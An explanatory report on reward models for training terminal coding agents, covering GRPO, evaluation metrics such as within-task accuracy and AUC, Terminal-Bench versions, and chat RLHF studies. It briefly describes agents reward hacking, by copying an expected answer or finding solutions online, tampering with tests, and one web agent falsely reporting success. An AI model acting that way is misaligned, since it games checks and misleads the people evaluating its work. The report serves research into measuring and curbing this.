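# Does a better reward model produce a better terminal coding agent?

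## What is a terminal coding agent, and how can a reward model train one?

A terminal coding agent is a language model that works on a computer by typing commands into a shell, a text interface for running programs, editing files and installing software. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, and the agent runs one command after another until it ends the attempt. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

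The score usually comes from automatic tests that inspect the result. It can also come from a reward model, a second model that reads the attempt and estimates how good it was without running those tests. Researchers commonly grade a reward model on pairs of attempts that they kept out of its training. Its held-out preference accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it gives the better attempt the higher score. Few experiments have checked whether this accuracy predicts how well a reward model works for training terminal agents.

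### The agent loop

Suppose an agent's task is to find the ten client addresses with the most requests in access.log, which holds a week of requests to a web server, and write them to top.txt, busiest first. The agent first prints a few lines of the log and sees that each begins with the client's address. It then runs a command that extracts the addresses, counts them, sorts the counts and writes the first ten to top.txt. When it prints the new file, it finds a count beside every address. The task requires only the addresses, so the agent removes the counts and ends the attempt. A test script that the agent never saw then checks the machine's final state. If top.txt exists, has ten lines and matches a list computed independently, the attempt earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.

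Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, write an attempt of this kind as a sequence

$$\tau = (u, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T)$$

where $u$ is the user's instruction, each $a_t$ is an action, each $o_t$ is the output that comes back, and the last action signals that the agent has finished. The benchmark attaches a label $y$, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The whole sequence is a trajectory, or rollout. The language model is the policy: given everything so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action.

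A harness is the software that passes the model's commands to the shell and returns their output. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same untrained model on the same tasks under four harnesses, and its success rate ranged from 29.0% to 49.4%. A score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

### Terminal-Bench and its versions

Most published results on terminal agents use Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that Stanford and the Laude Institute launched in 2025. According to the original announcement, each task comes with its own Docker environment (a disposable, self-contained machine image), a human-verified solution, and a set of test cases. The tasks include configuring networks, analysing data and handling security vulnerabilities. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, generally averaged over several runs of the whole set, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*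 page. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, dates the main releases as follows.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, curated set |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New task set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, others revised |

*Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents solved less than 65% of the tasks in version 2.0 of the benchmark. Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark itself. The notes on version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list the causes: outside software had changed since the tasks were built, time or memory limits were too tight for a valid solution, or the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected Spark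 SQL, a different dialect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of the agents changed little (a rank correlation of 0.958).

Frontier models have since come close to the maximum score on version 2.1. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page with 91.4%. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) table for 1 October gives that model 85.02% and puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64%, so a model's score can differ by several points depending on who tests it.

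Version 3.0 spread the models' scores out again. The Terminal-Bench team reported that the best entry at its release, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.4% of the tasks, and that two Claude models 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 were 12.7 points apart on version 3.0. The team also changed the grading so that it saves the files an agent produces and runs the tests on them in a separate container. This blocks many ways of tampering with the tests and lets the team regrade old attempts.

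For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave every task the same eight-hour limit, removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Under its new version numbering, agents must rerun the tasks when the first digit changes, but only the grading needs repeating when the second does. Version 4.1 therefore has the same 66 tasks as 4.0, with updated tests. The current leaders on 4.0 are Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page. Newer models account for some of the rise from 34%, and the revised tasks and longer time limits may also have contributed.

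Academic groups mostly train much smaller models, for which version 2.1 is still hard. They also use Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set that the OpenThoughts-Agent team published in February 2026 for quick comparisons during development. Versions 3.0 and 4.0 are probably too difficult to show differences between small models.

### One step of group-relative training

Group-relative training is the usual way to turn scores into changes in the policy. Its best-known form is GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The trainer takes one task and has the current policy attempt it $G$ times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. The attempts differ because the model samples its words at random. A verifier, meaning anything that scores attempts, assigns attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. The trainer then computes how far each reward lies from the group's average:

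$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Many implementations also divide $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result is the attempt's advantage. The last part of the step changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |\tau_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is a token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in attempt $i$, $h_{i,t}$ is everything that came before it, and $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in that attempt. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Working systems add a safeguard against changing the policy too far in one step.

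If two of eight attempts at the log task pass, the mean reward is 0.25. Each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these to about +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the step provides no training signal.

Subtracting the group's mean cancels any shift that a reward model applies equally to all attempts at a task, such as scoring easy tasks higher and hard ones lower. Only the order and spacing of scores within a task affect training. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so four failed attempts with scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 produce exactly the same advantages as four attempts with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. When every attempt in a group fails, a reward model can therefore produce a full-strength update from score differences that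 may be noise, whereas pass/fail tests would produce no update.

### How a reward model learns to score attempts

One method starts from preferences. The developer collects pairs of attempts at the same task and marks the better one, either by asking people or by pairing an attempt that passed the tests with one that failed. The reward model reads an attempt $\tau$ and outputs a number $s(\tau)$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the gap between two such numbers into a probability that the first attempt is the better one. Training minimises

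$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(\tau^{+}) - s(\tau^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\tau^{+}$ is the preferred attempt. If the reward model puts the better attempt ahead by 2, it has given the correct order a probability of 88% and the loss is small, about 0.13. If it puts the better attempt behind by 2, the loss is about 2.13. Only the gap enters the formula, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning alone.

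The other method treats the problem as a yes/no question. The reward model reads a single trajectory and outputs a probability $p$ that it succeeded, and training minimises

$$L = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

with $y$ from the tests or from some other record of success. The output has a scale that a reader can check: of the attempts that receive 0.8, about 80% should have succeeded. A developer can also skip training and prompt a general language model to grade attempts against written criteria.

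Labels are the bottleneck in either case. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model, which they call a critic, mainly on real work between programmers and agents, divided into 151,837 segments that each run from a request to its completion. Real work seldom comes with a test suite that can show whether the agent succeeded, so they used proxies such as code survival, the fraction of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged code. Only 4% of segments had that label. To use the rest, they had a language model annotate the segments for 24 behavioural features, such as insufficient testing and misunderstood intent, and trained the critic to predict these features along with success.

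A trained reward model can be used in several ways. Its score $s_i$ can be the only reward, replacing $r_i$ in the group formula. It can also supplement the tests, for instance with $r_i = y_i + \lambda s_i$, where a small weight $\lambda$ lets the tests still separate passes from failures while the reward model ranks attempts with the same test result. Finally, the reward model can score intermediate steps. The basic formula gives one advantage to a whole attempt, so a useless detour in a successful attempt gains as much probability as the command that solved the problem. A reliable score after each command would assign credit more accurately, but the reward model would have to score unfinished work.

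In selection, the agent makes several attempts and the user keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. On SWE-bench, a collection of bug fixes from open-source projects, Wang and colleagues used a critic to choose among eight attempts and gained 15.9 percentage points over a random pick, counting only the tasks where reranking could change the result. They also used the critic to stop unpromising work early and to pick out real-world segments for further supervised training. They propose it as a reward for reinforcement learning too, but a gain in selection is weak evidence for that use. Reinforcement learning changes the policy over hundreds of updates towards whatever the critic rewards, including the critic's mistakes.

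### What tests achieve without a reward model

Any claim that a reward model helps needs a baseline, and TMax, from Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is a good open one. TMax uses only test results as its reward. Gemini 3 Pro generated its 13,565 training environments from combinations of subject area, skill, difficulty and other attributes, and a later pass repaired faulty tests. A smaller Gemini model solved 49% of a sample of the tasks on the first try and 60% within eight tries, so the tasks are not trivial.

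The training algorithm is DPPO, a variant of GRPO that ignores tokens whose probability differs too much between the system that generates attempts and the system that updates the weights. Each batch contains eight tasks with 32 attempts each, so a run of 500 steps learns from 128,000 attempts. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the trainer discards those attempts and samples another task to fill the batch. Each attempt can use at most 64 tool calls.

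Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, rose from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite. The Lite score is probably slightly inflated, because the team used Lite scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. The model also improved on tasks outside its training set, including SWE-bench Verified, and in three harnesses it had not trained with. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 4B model rose from 15.5% to 24.6%, but the 27B model, which started from the stronger Qwen 3.6, rose only from 43.6% to 43.9%, a difference within the noise.

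Ivison and colleagues also ran their algorithm on twelve other task sets. The resulting scores on version 2.1 ranged from 15.9%, below the untrained model's score, to 28.8%. The choice of tasks can matter as much as everything else in the recipe, so a comparison of reward models would be hard to interpret if the tasks also varied.

If tests alone can do this much, the case for adding a reward model depends on what tests lack. A person or model must write a working environment and a sound check for every task. A reward model removes only the need for the check, because the agent still needs a machine to work on. Tests also give a sparse signal. Ivison and colleagues put the rate of all-zero results, where every attempt in a group fails, at roughly 40%, and those attempts yield no update. Easy tasks also waste attempts, because every attempt in a group succeeds. On one older task set, the trainer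 needed up to seven times the minimum number of attempts to fill a batch.

Tests are also incomplete. An agent that deleted the log while producing a correct top.txt would still pass the log task's script. Wang and colleagues argue that programmers also want a change they can review and maintain, and no pass/fail script measures that directly. Most everyday requests have no tests. A reward model does not automatically make up for these shortcomings. Critics that Wang and colleagues trained only on benchmark attempts predicted real-world outcomes no better than chance.

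### The question, and two meanings of "better"

Suppose we train two copies of the same policy on the same tasks, with the same algorithm and budget, but use a different reward model for each. One reward model has higher held-out preference accuracy than the other. We then give both copies new tasks that neither the policies nor the reward models have seen. Does the copy trained with the more accurate reward model behave better?

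A "better" agent can mean one that passes the hidden tests on more tasks, or one that solves more tasks cleanly, passing the tests without a detected shortcut. In the log example, an agent might find the expected list in a forgotten folder and copy it into top.txt, which would pass the tests even though the agent had counted nothing. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* calls this reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to complete a task without showing the ability the task was meant to measure. Most commonly, the agent finds the solution on the internet. The benchmark's organisers give attempts that involve reward hacking a score of 0, and they require a record of the agent's actions for every attempt that passes.

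The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose one agent passes 30 of 100 tasks, two of them by a shortcut, and another passes 34, ten of them by a shortcut. The second agent passes more tasks but has fewer clean successes, 24 compared with 28. A reward model could push an agent either way, depending on the labels the reward model was trained on. If it learned to predict test results, its training data counts a shortcut that passes the tests as a success, and the more accurate it becomes, the more reliably it will reward that shortcut. If its labels came from people who read the whole attempt, it may learn to give the same shortcut a lower score, and it will then look less accurate when it is checked against test results.

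## How is the quality of a reward model for agents measured?

Researchers grade a reward model by comparing its scores for an agent's attempts with their known quality. At least six formulas for this comparison are in common use, and the same reward model can look excellent under one and worthless under another. The known quality may come from hidden tests, experts or people's preferences, which often disagree.

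### Six measures

In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the reward model's score for attempt $i$, and $y_i$ is the attempt's label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

For $M$ unseen pairs, each with a better attempt $\tau_m^{+}$ and a worse one $\tau_m^{-}$, held-out preference accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[s(\tau_m^{+}) > s(\tau_m^{-})\big]$$

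Random guessing gives 50%. The formula leaves out the gap between the two scores, although group-relative training uses that gap. The result also depends heavily on the choice of pairs. A flawless attempt is easy to tell from a hopeless one. If the two attempts come from different tasks, a reward model can often rank them correctly just by recognising which task is easier.

Within-task accuracy removes that shortcut. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, compute it for a group of attempts at one task as

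$$\text{Acc}_{\text{task}} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\mathbf 1[y_i\neq y_j]\;\mathbf 1\big[(s_i-s_j)(y_i-y_j)>0\big]}{\sum_{i<j}\mathbf 1[y_i\neq y_j]}$$

The denominator counts the pairs with one success and one failure, and the numerator counts those the reward model ordered correctly. A tie counts as an error here. Other researchers give it half credit, which can change the accuracy considerably. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare two attempts at a Terminal-Bench task, speeding up a database query. Over 100 repetitions on a five-point scale, it scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and gave both the same score 88 times. Its accuracy is 12% if ties are errors, 56% with half credit and 100% if ties are excluded. Kwok and colleagues then replaced the most likely grade with an average over all five grades, weighted by the probability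 the model assigned to each. The ties disappeared, and the correct attempt scored higher 69 times.

Tasks where every attempt passes or every attempt fails contribute no pairs, so within-task accuracy doesn't measure the reward model on them. This gap matters because a reward model can help or harm most when every attempt fails. Checking its scores on those tasks requires finer labels than pass and fail.

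AUC compares every success with every failure in the data:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of successes and failures. A value of 0.5 means the scores carry no information, and 1 means that every success outscores every failure. Researchers often pool attempts from all tasks, as Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) did in *SWE-RM*, which presents a reward model for software agents. They used 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks. Pooling almost erases the comparisons that matter for group-relative training. With equal numbers of attempts at each of $T$ tasks, at most one success–failure pair in $T$ compares attempts at the same task. For 500 tasks, that is 0.2% of the pairs.

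Expected calibration error (ECE) treats each score as a stated probability of success. It sorts the $n$ attempts into $B$ bins by score and compares each bin's average score $\bar s_b$ with its success rate $\bar y_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar s_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of attempts in bin $b$. A perfect value is 0. A reward model can reach it by giving every attempt the overall success rate, without telling any two attempts apart. The formula also makes no sense for a reward model trained on preferences, whose scores have no fixed scale.

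RM@k measures selection. For each task $t$, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of $k$ attempts, and the result is the share of picks that succeed:

$$\text{RM@}k = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_{t,\,i^*(t)}, \qquad i^*(t)=\arg\max_{i\le k}\, s_{t,i}$$

RM@k considers only the attempt that the reward model scores highest, even though training uses the score of every attempt. RM@k also depends on the agent that made the attempts, so it has to be compared with the success rates of random and perfect picks. Yao and colleagues took eight attempts per task by the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 bug fixes. Random picks solved 58.6% of the tasks, and perfect picks would have solved 76.2%. SWE-RM's picks solved 61.6%, achieving about a sixth of the possible gain over random picks.

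The rate of tied top scores is the share of tasks in which at least two attempts share the highest score:

$$\text{Tie} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\Big[\#\{i : s_{t,i}=\max_j s_{t,j}\}\ge 2\Big]$$

How often a reward model ties for its top score doesn't show whether its scores are right. In the Nemotron test, Agentic Rubrics, in which a language model writes a checklist for each task, tied at the top on 57.2% of tasks, and its picks solved 62.8%. The critic that Wang, Chen and colleagues trained on real programming sessions tied on only 1.4%, but its picks solved 58.4%, no better than random picks. That critic did well in its developers' own selection test, which used other agents.

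### Two tasks that pull the measures apart

Suppose nine of ten attempts at an easy task succeed, but only one of ten attempts at a hard task does. Reward model A scores every attempt at the easy task 0.9 and every attempt at the hard task 0.1.

Suppose a reward model scores all ten attempts at an easy task 0.9 and all ten at a hard task 0.1, and nine of the easy attempts and one of the hard attempts succeed. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, because the success rate at each score equals the score. Its pooled AUC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher, counting ties as half. Of the 100 pairs, the success scores higher in 81, ties in 18 and scores lower in one, so the AUC is 0.90. But group-relative training computes advantages by comparing scores within a task. Those scores are all equal here, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

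A hypothetical reward model B has the opposite strengths. It scores successes 0.2 and failures 0.1 on the easy task, and successes 0.9 and failures 0.8 on the hard one.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUC | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.73 |
| Within-task accuracy, ties as errors | 0% | 100% |
| RM@10, ties broken at random | 50% | 100% |
| Tied top scores | 100% | 50% |

Model B produces exactly the same advantages as the hidden tests if the trainer subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, even though B does very badly on the first two rows. Without the division, B's advantages have the same signs as those from the hidden tests but are a tenth as large. B's remaining tie is harmless because it is among nine successes.

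A real reward model is unlikely to behave like B, but the example shows that pooled AUC and ECE can both mislead. Yao and colleagues prove this in general. Group-relative training cancels out any score shift shared by all attempts in a group, and selection depends only on the order of the scores, so neither requires calibration across tasks.

Shum and colleagues recommend reporting AUC and calibration alongside RM@k, because two of their reward models had nearly equal selection gains but behaved very differently as training rewards. This is good evidence that RM@k leaves out something that matters for training, but it doesn't show that pooled AUC or ECE measures it, since a reward model that separates good from bad attempts within tasks will usually score better on both. Absolute calibration clearly helps with other jobs, such as deciding whether to accept a single attempt or abandon one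 halfway.

### Benchmarks built from agent attempts

Several groups have published labelled sets of agent attempts for testing reward models. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which covers agents that call software tools during a conversation. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that use a web browser. For terminal work, the nearest equivalent is the sample of Terminal-Bench 2.0 attempts on which Kwok and colleagues tested their grading method. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) released a much larger set of attempts at repairing software.

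| Test set | Size | Source of labels | Best score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-RewardBench | 1,171 pairs | Panel of language models, plus a human audit | 69.96% of pairs | Best-of-4 selection |
| AgentRewardBench | 1,302 attempts | Six experts | 69.8% precision | Neither selection nor training |
| Kwok and colleagues | 200 attempts | Hidden tests | 78.3% within-task accuracy | Best-of-5 selection |
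| Hu and Chong | 43,445 attempts | Unit tests | 78% accuracy | Neither selection nor training |

None of the four groups checked whether a higher score on its test set leads to a better agent after reinforcement learning. Kwok and colleagues used their grader as a training reward, but only for a robot policy and mathematics problems. For chat models, RewardBench 2 and PPE compared benchmark scores with training results.

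Plan-RewardBench has four families of cases: refusing unsafe requests, recognising when no tool fits, planning, and recovering from errors. Wang, Hu and colleagues took about 70% of the attempts from ordinary runs by various models. They made the rest by planting errors, to get worse attempts that are hard to spot. In some of these, a language model changed only the agent's words in a good attempt and left the tool calls intact, so that length and style would do little to reveal the worse attempt. A panel of language models scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and a separate pass confirmed each pair. In the audit, two people independently judged 291 pairs, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. Because this measures people's agreement with each other, it is weaker evidence about their agreement with the panel.

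Alibaba's Qwen-Plus has the highest average, at 69.96%, but seven other general models and one trained reward model are within 1.5 points of it. The average covers seven splits, the smallest of which has 51 pairs, so sampling error alone is about 1.6 points. Qwen-Plus also generated some of the attempts, which may have helped it. No judge is best at everything. GPT-5 is best on refusals, at 84.80%, while open reward models that output a single number do little better than chance on them.

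Input length is a bigger concern for terminal agents. Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench falls sharply as inputs get longer, and several judges do worse than random guessing above 32,000 tokens. Shum and colleagues found that only 12.5% of their attempts at software tasks fit within that length.

A small test suggests that judges with higher accuracy on Plan-RewardBench are also better at choosing among an agent's attempts. Wang, Hu and colleagues had five judges choose among four attempts on BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark. Choosing at random scored 49.32, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.47. Qwen-Plus reached 55.14, while the weakest judge, with 50.67% accuracy on Plan-RewardBench, reached 49.41. The other three scored in between, in nearly the same order as their Plan-RewardBench accuracies.

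AgentRewardBench measures how well judges evaluate single attempts. Experts reviewed attempts by four agents at 351 web tasks and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. On the subset that two annotators reviewed, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues graded twelve judges mainly by precision, the share of attempts judged successful that experts also judged successful. None reached 70%, so at least 30% of each judge's positive verdicts were wrong. The judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do better. A common error was accepting the agent's own account of what it had done. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the statement. Side effects were even harder to judge. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini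 flagged one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

On the terminal attempts, Kwok and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's within-task accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5% by using a finer scale, and to 78.3% by averaging grades for three separate criteria. Using the same approach to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have given 92.1%. The sample of 200 attempts is small and mixes several harnesses. During training, a reward model has to compare attempts by one policy, which may be harder to tell apart than attempts made with different harnesses.

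### Accuracy without a baseline

Hu and Chong's results show why accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read an attempt and answer yes or no on whether it succeeded. Accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after supervised training and 78% after reinforcement learning. But 28,741 of the 43,445 test attempts had passed, so a model that always answered yes would also score 66%. On the test attempts from R2E-Gym, one of three task collections, the final model scored 62%, below the 68% it would have scored by always answering yes.

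Averaging the share of successes it labels correctly (85%) with the share of failures it labels correctly (64%) corrects for this and gives 75%, up from 65% after supervised training, so the training did help. For a verifier that answers only yes or no, this average equals AUC with half credit for ties. If used as a reward, however, a yes-or-no answer would often be the same for every attempt in a group. Hu and Chong leave that use to future work.

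Recall, the share of faulty attempts that a judge catches, can mislead in the same way. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but only because it flagged clean runs that often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rate at which the judge flags the clean originals, which brings the result to zero. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 clean runs. The information a reward model receives can therefore matter as much as the model itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that must inspect the state of the environment and gather their own evidence.

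### Ranking models and ranking attempts

Two sensible measures can also disagree about which judge is better. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used two of its models as judges to grade web pages that eight coding models wrote for 671 tasks. Each judge saw the code and screenshots and worked through a checklist averaging 26 items. The team then compared the results with human annotations in two ways.

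| Judge | Rank correlation across the eight models | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.810 | 40.4% |

Qwen3.6-Max is better at judging which model is best overall, but Qwen3.7-Plus more reliably picks the better of two pages. Ties presumably count as a third outcome in each comparison, because with only two outcomes, agreement below 50% would be worse than guessing.

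High correlation can coexist with poor agreement because errors on single pages average out over hundreds of tasks. Suppose one model's page is always better, but a judge picks it only 55% of the time, with independent errors. Over 671 tasks, the judge will still rank that model higher more than 99% of the time. Group-relative training averages out errors much less, since each update compares a handful of attempts at one task. Random errors may average out over many updates, but a consistent bias towards some feature of the attempts will not.

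The lead in rank correlation is also fragile. Eight models form 28 pairs, and judging by Kendall's tau, the Qwen Team's other rank statistic, one judge put three of those pairs in the wrong order and the other put four. Qwen3.7-Plus got 971 more of the 15,698 single comparisons right than the other judge did. The difference in agreement on single comparisons is therefore better supported, and agreement is also more relevant to choosing a training reward. The Qwen Team did not train a policy with each of these judges, so its experiments cannot show which measure predicts training results.

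### What counts as the right answer

Every measure above assumes that its labels are correct. For software and terminal work, the labels usually come from hidden tests, which take few resources to run and apply the same standard each time. These tests record only the final result, so they can't separate the "lucky passes" that *AgentLens* (2026) describes from other passes. *AgentLens* scores how an agent worked by comparing its steps with those of several passing solutions. *Veritas* (2026) tests the official checkers of agent benchmarks by running them on attempts whose correctness is already known, to decide which of their verdicts can serve as labels.

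AgentRewardBench shows how much the choice matters, because its tasks have both expert labels and the official rule-based checks. The rules accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that experts judged successful, so a judge that agreed perfectly with the experts would have a precision of 55.9% when measured against the rules. In one rejected attempt, an agent asked for a national park answered with a full sentence naming Acadia, but the rule accepted only the bare name. The choice can also reverse a ranking. On WebArena, one of the web benchmarks, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-VL (42.3% against 33.3%), but Qwen2.5-VL did better under the rules (29.5% against 25.6%).

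Human preferences can cover things that no test checks, such as how a web page looks, but they can also be wrong. The Qwen Team noticed that annotators tended to favour web pages that looked impressive but did not work, and that a detailed checklist reduced this problem. The team regards every verifier as only a proxy for what the user wants.

In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) doubts that a general benchmark of reward models can be very useful, because what counts as a good answer depends on the application. In one of Gehrmann's tests, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters was better than much larger language models at judging translations from English into Chinese (86% against 80%), but worse at judging translations from Chinese into English (59% against 77%).

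A developer of terminal agents therefore has to choose labels that fit the goal. If the goal is to pass more hidden tests, the natural measure is within-task accuracy against test results, on attempts by the policy to be trained. If the goal is more successes without shortcuts, someone has to read the passing attempts and mark where the agent took shortcuts. Of the four test sets, only AgentRewardBench has expert labels for what the agent did along the way, and its agents work in web browsers rather than terminals.

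## Did more accurate reward models produce better chat models?

More accurate reward models produced better chat models only up to a point. Several research groups have trained chat models with reward models of differing accuracy. Very inaccurate reward models produced worse chat models, but among reasonably accurate ones, higher accuracy rarely predicted a better result. Accuracy was much better at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers.

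Researchers call this kind of training RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of the experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of averaging over a group. In chat training, PPO usually maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ is the same policy before training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. One study used DPO (direct preference optimisation) instead, which trains the policy on a fixed set of better and worse responses. The reward model's only job there is to choose the pairs.

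### Four studies from 2024

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared reward models of two sizes, each trained on two datasets. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) corrupted the training data to produce reward models of differing quality. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) used reward models saved at successive stages of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) used nine popular reward models to train chat models, then had people vote on the chat models.

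| Study | Reward models | Policy | Training | Outcome measure | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 4 | Tulu 2 13B | PPO | Average of 11 benchmarks | Highest accuracy, lowest average |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, forming 90 pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PPO, $\beta=0$ | Score from another reward model | Pearson correlation 0.64 |
| Chen and colleagues | A range of saved stages | T5, three sizes | PPO, stopped at a KL limit | Scores from separate reward models | Best results at moderate accuracy |
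| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | 12,190 human votes | Pearson correlation up to 0.80 |

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the most controlled. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. One reward model then served as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, and rotating that role gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared a policy $\pi$ trained on the substitute with a policy $\pi^*$ trained on the standard itself:

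$$\text{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is a policy's average score under the standard. A value of 1 means that the substitute worked as well as the standard. Accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with this ratio after PPO, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Substitutes with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

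The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent pairs would. Reversed labels are also a simple kind of error. A real reward model is more likely to have a consistent bias, such as scoring long answers too highly, which a policy can learn to exploit.

Wen and colleagues also tested which measure of reward model quality best predicts PPO results. Accuracy on two responses per prompt had a rank correlation of 0.64 with those results, and several measures based on five responses per prompt reached 0.67 to 0.69. Expected calibration error had almost no correlation with them (0.06), which is direct evidence that calibration is a poor guide to choosing a training reward, at least for chat. Testing the reward models on the policy's own responses gave a slightly higher correlation than the original test set did (0.65 against 0.61), but the difference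 was within the margin of error.

The four reward models in Ivison and colleagues' study had very different scores on RewardBench, the standard accuracy benchmark at the time.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Maths after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, one dataset | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, one dataset | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
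| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

All four reward models raised the policy's average well above its starting value of 56.8, but the results are within 1.2 points of each other. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the lowest average. Only the 70B reward model trained on one dataset produced a higher average than the weakest reward model, mainly because of its maths result.

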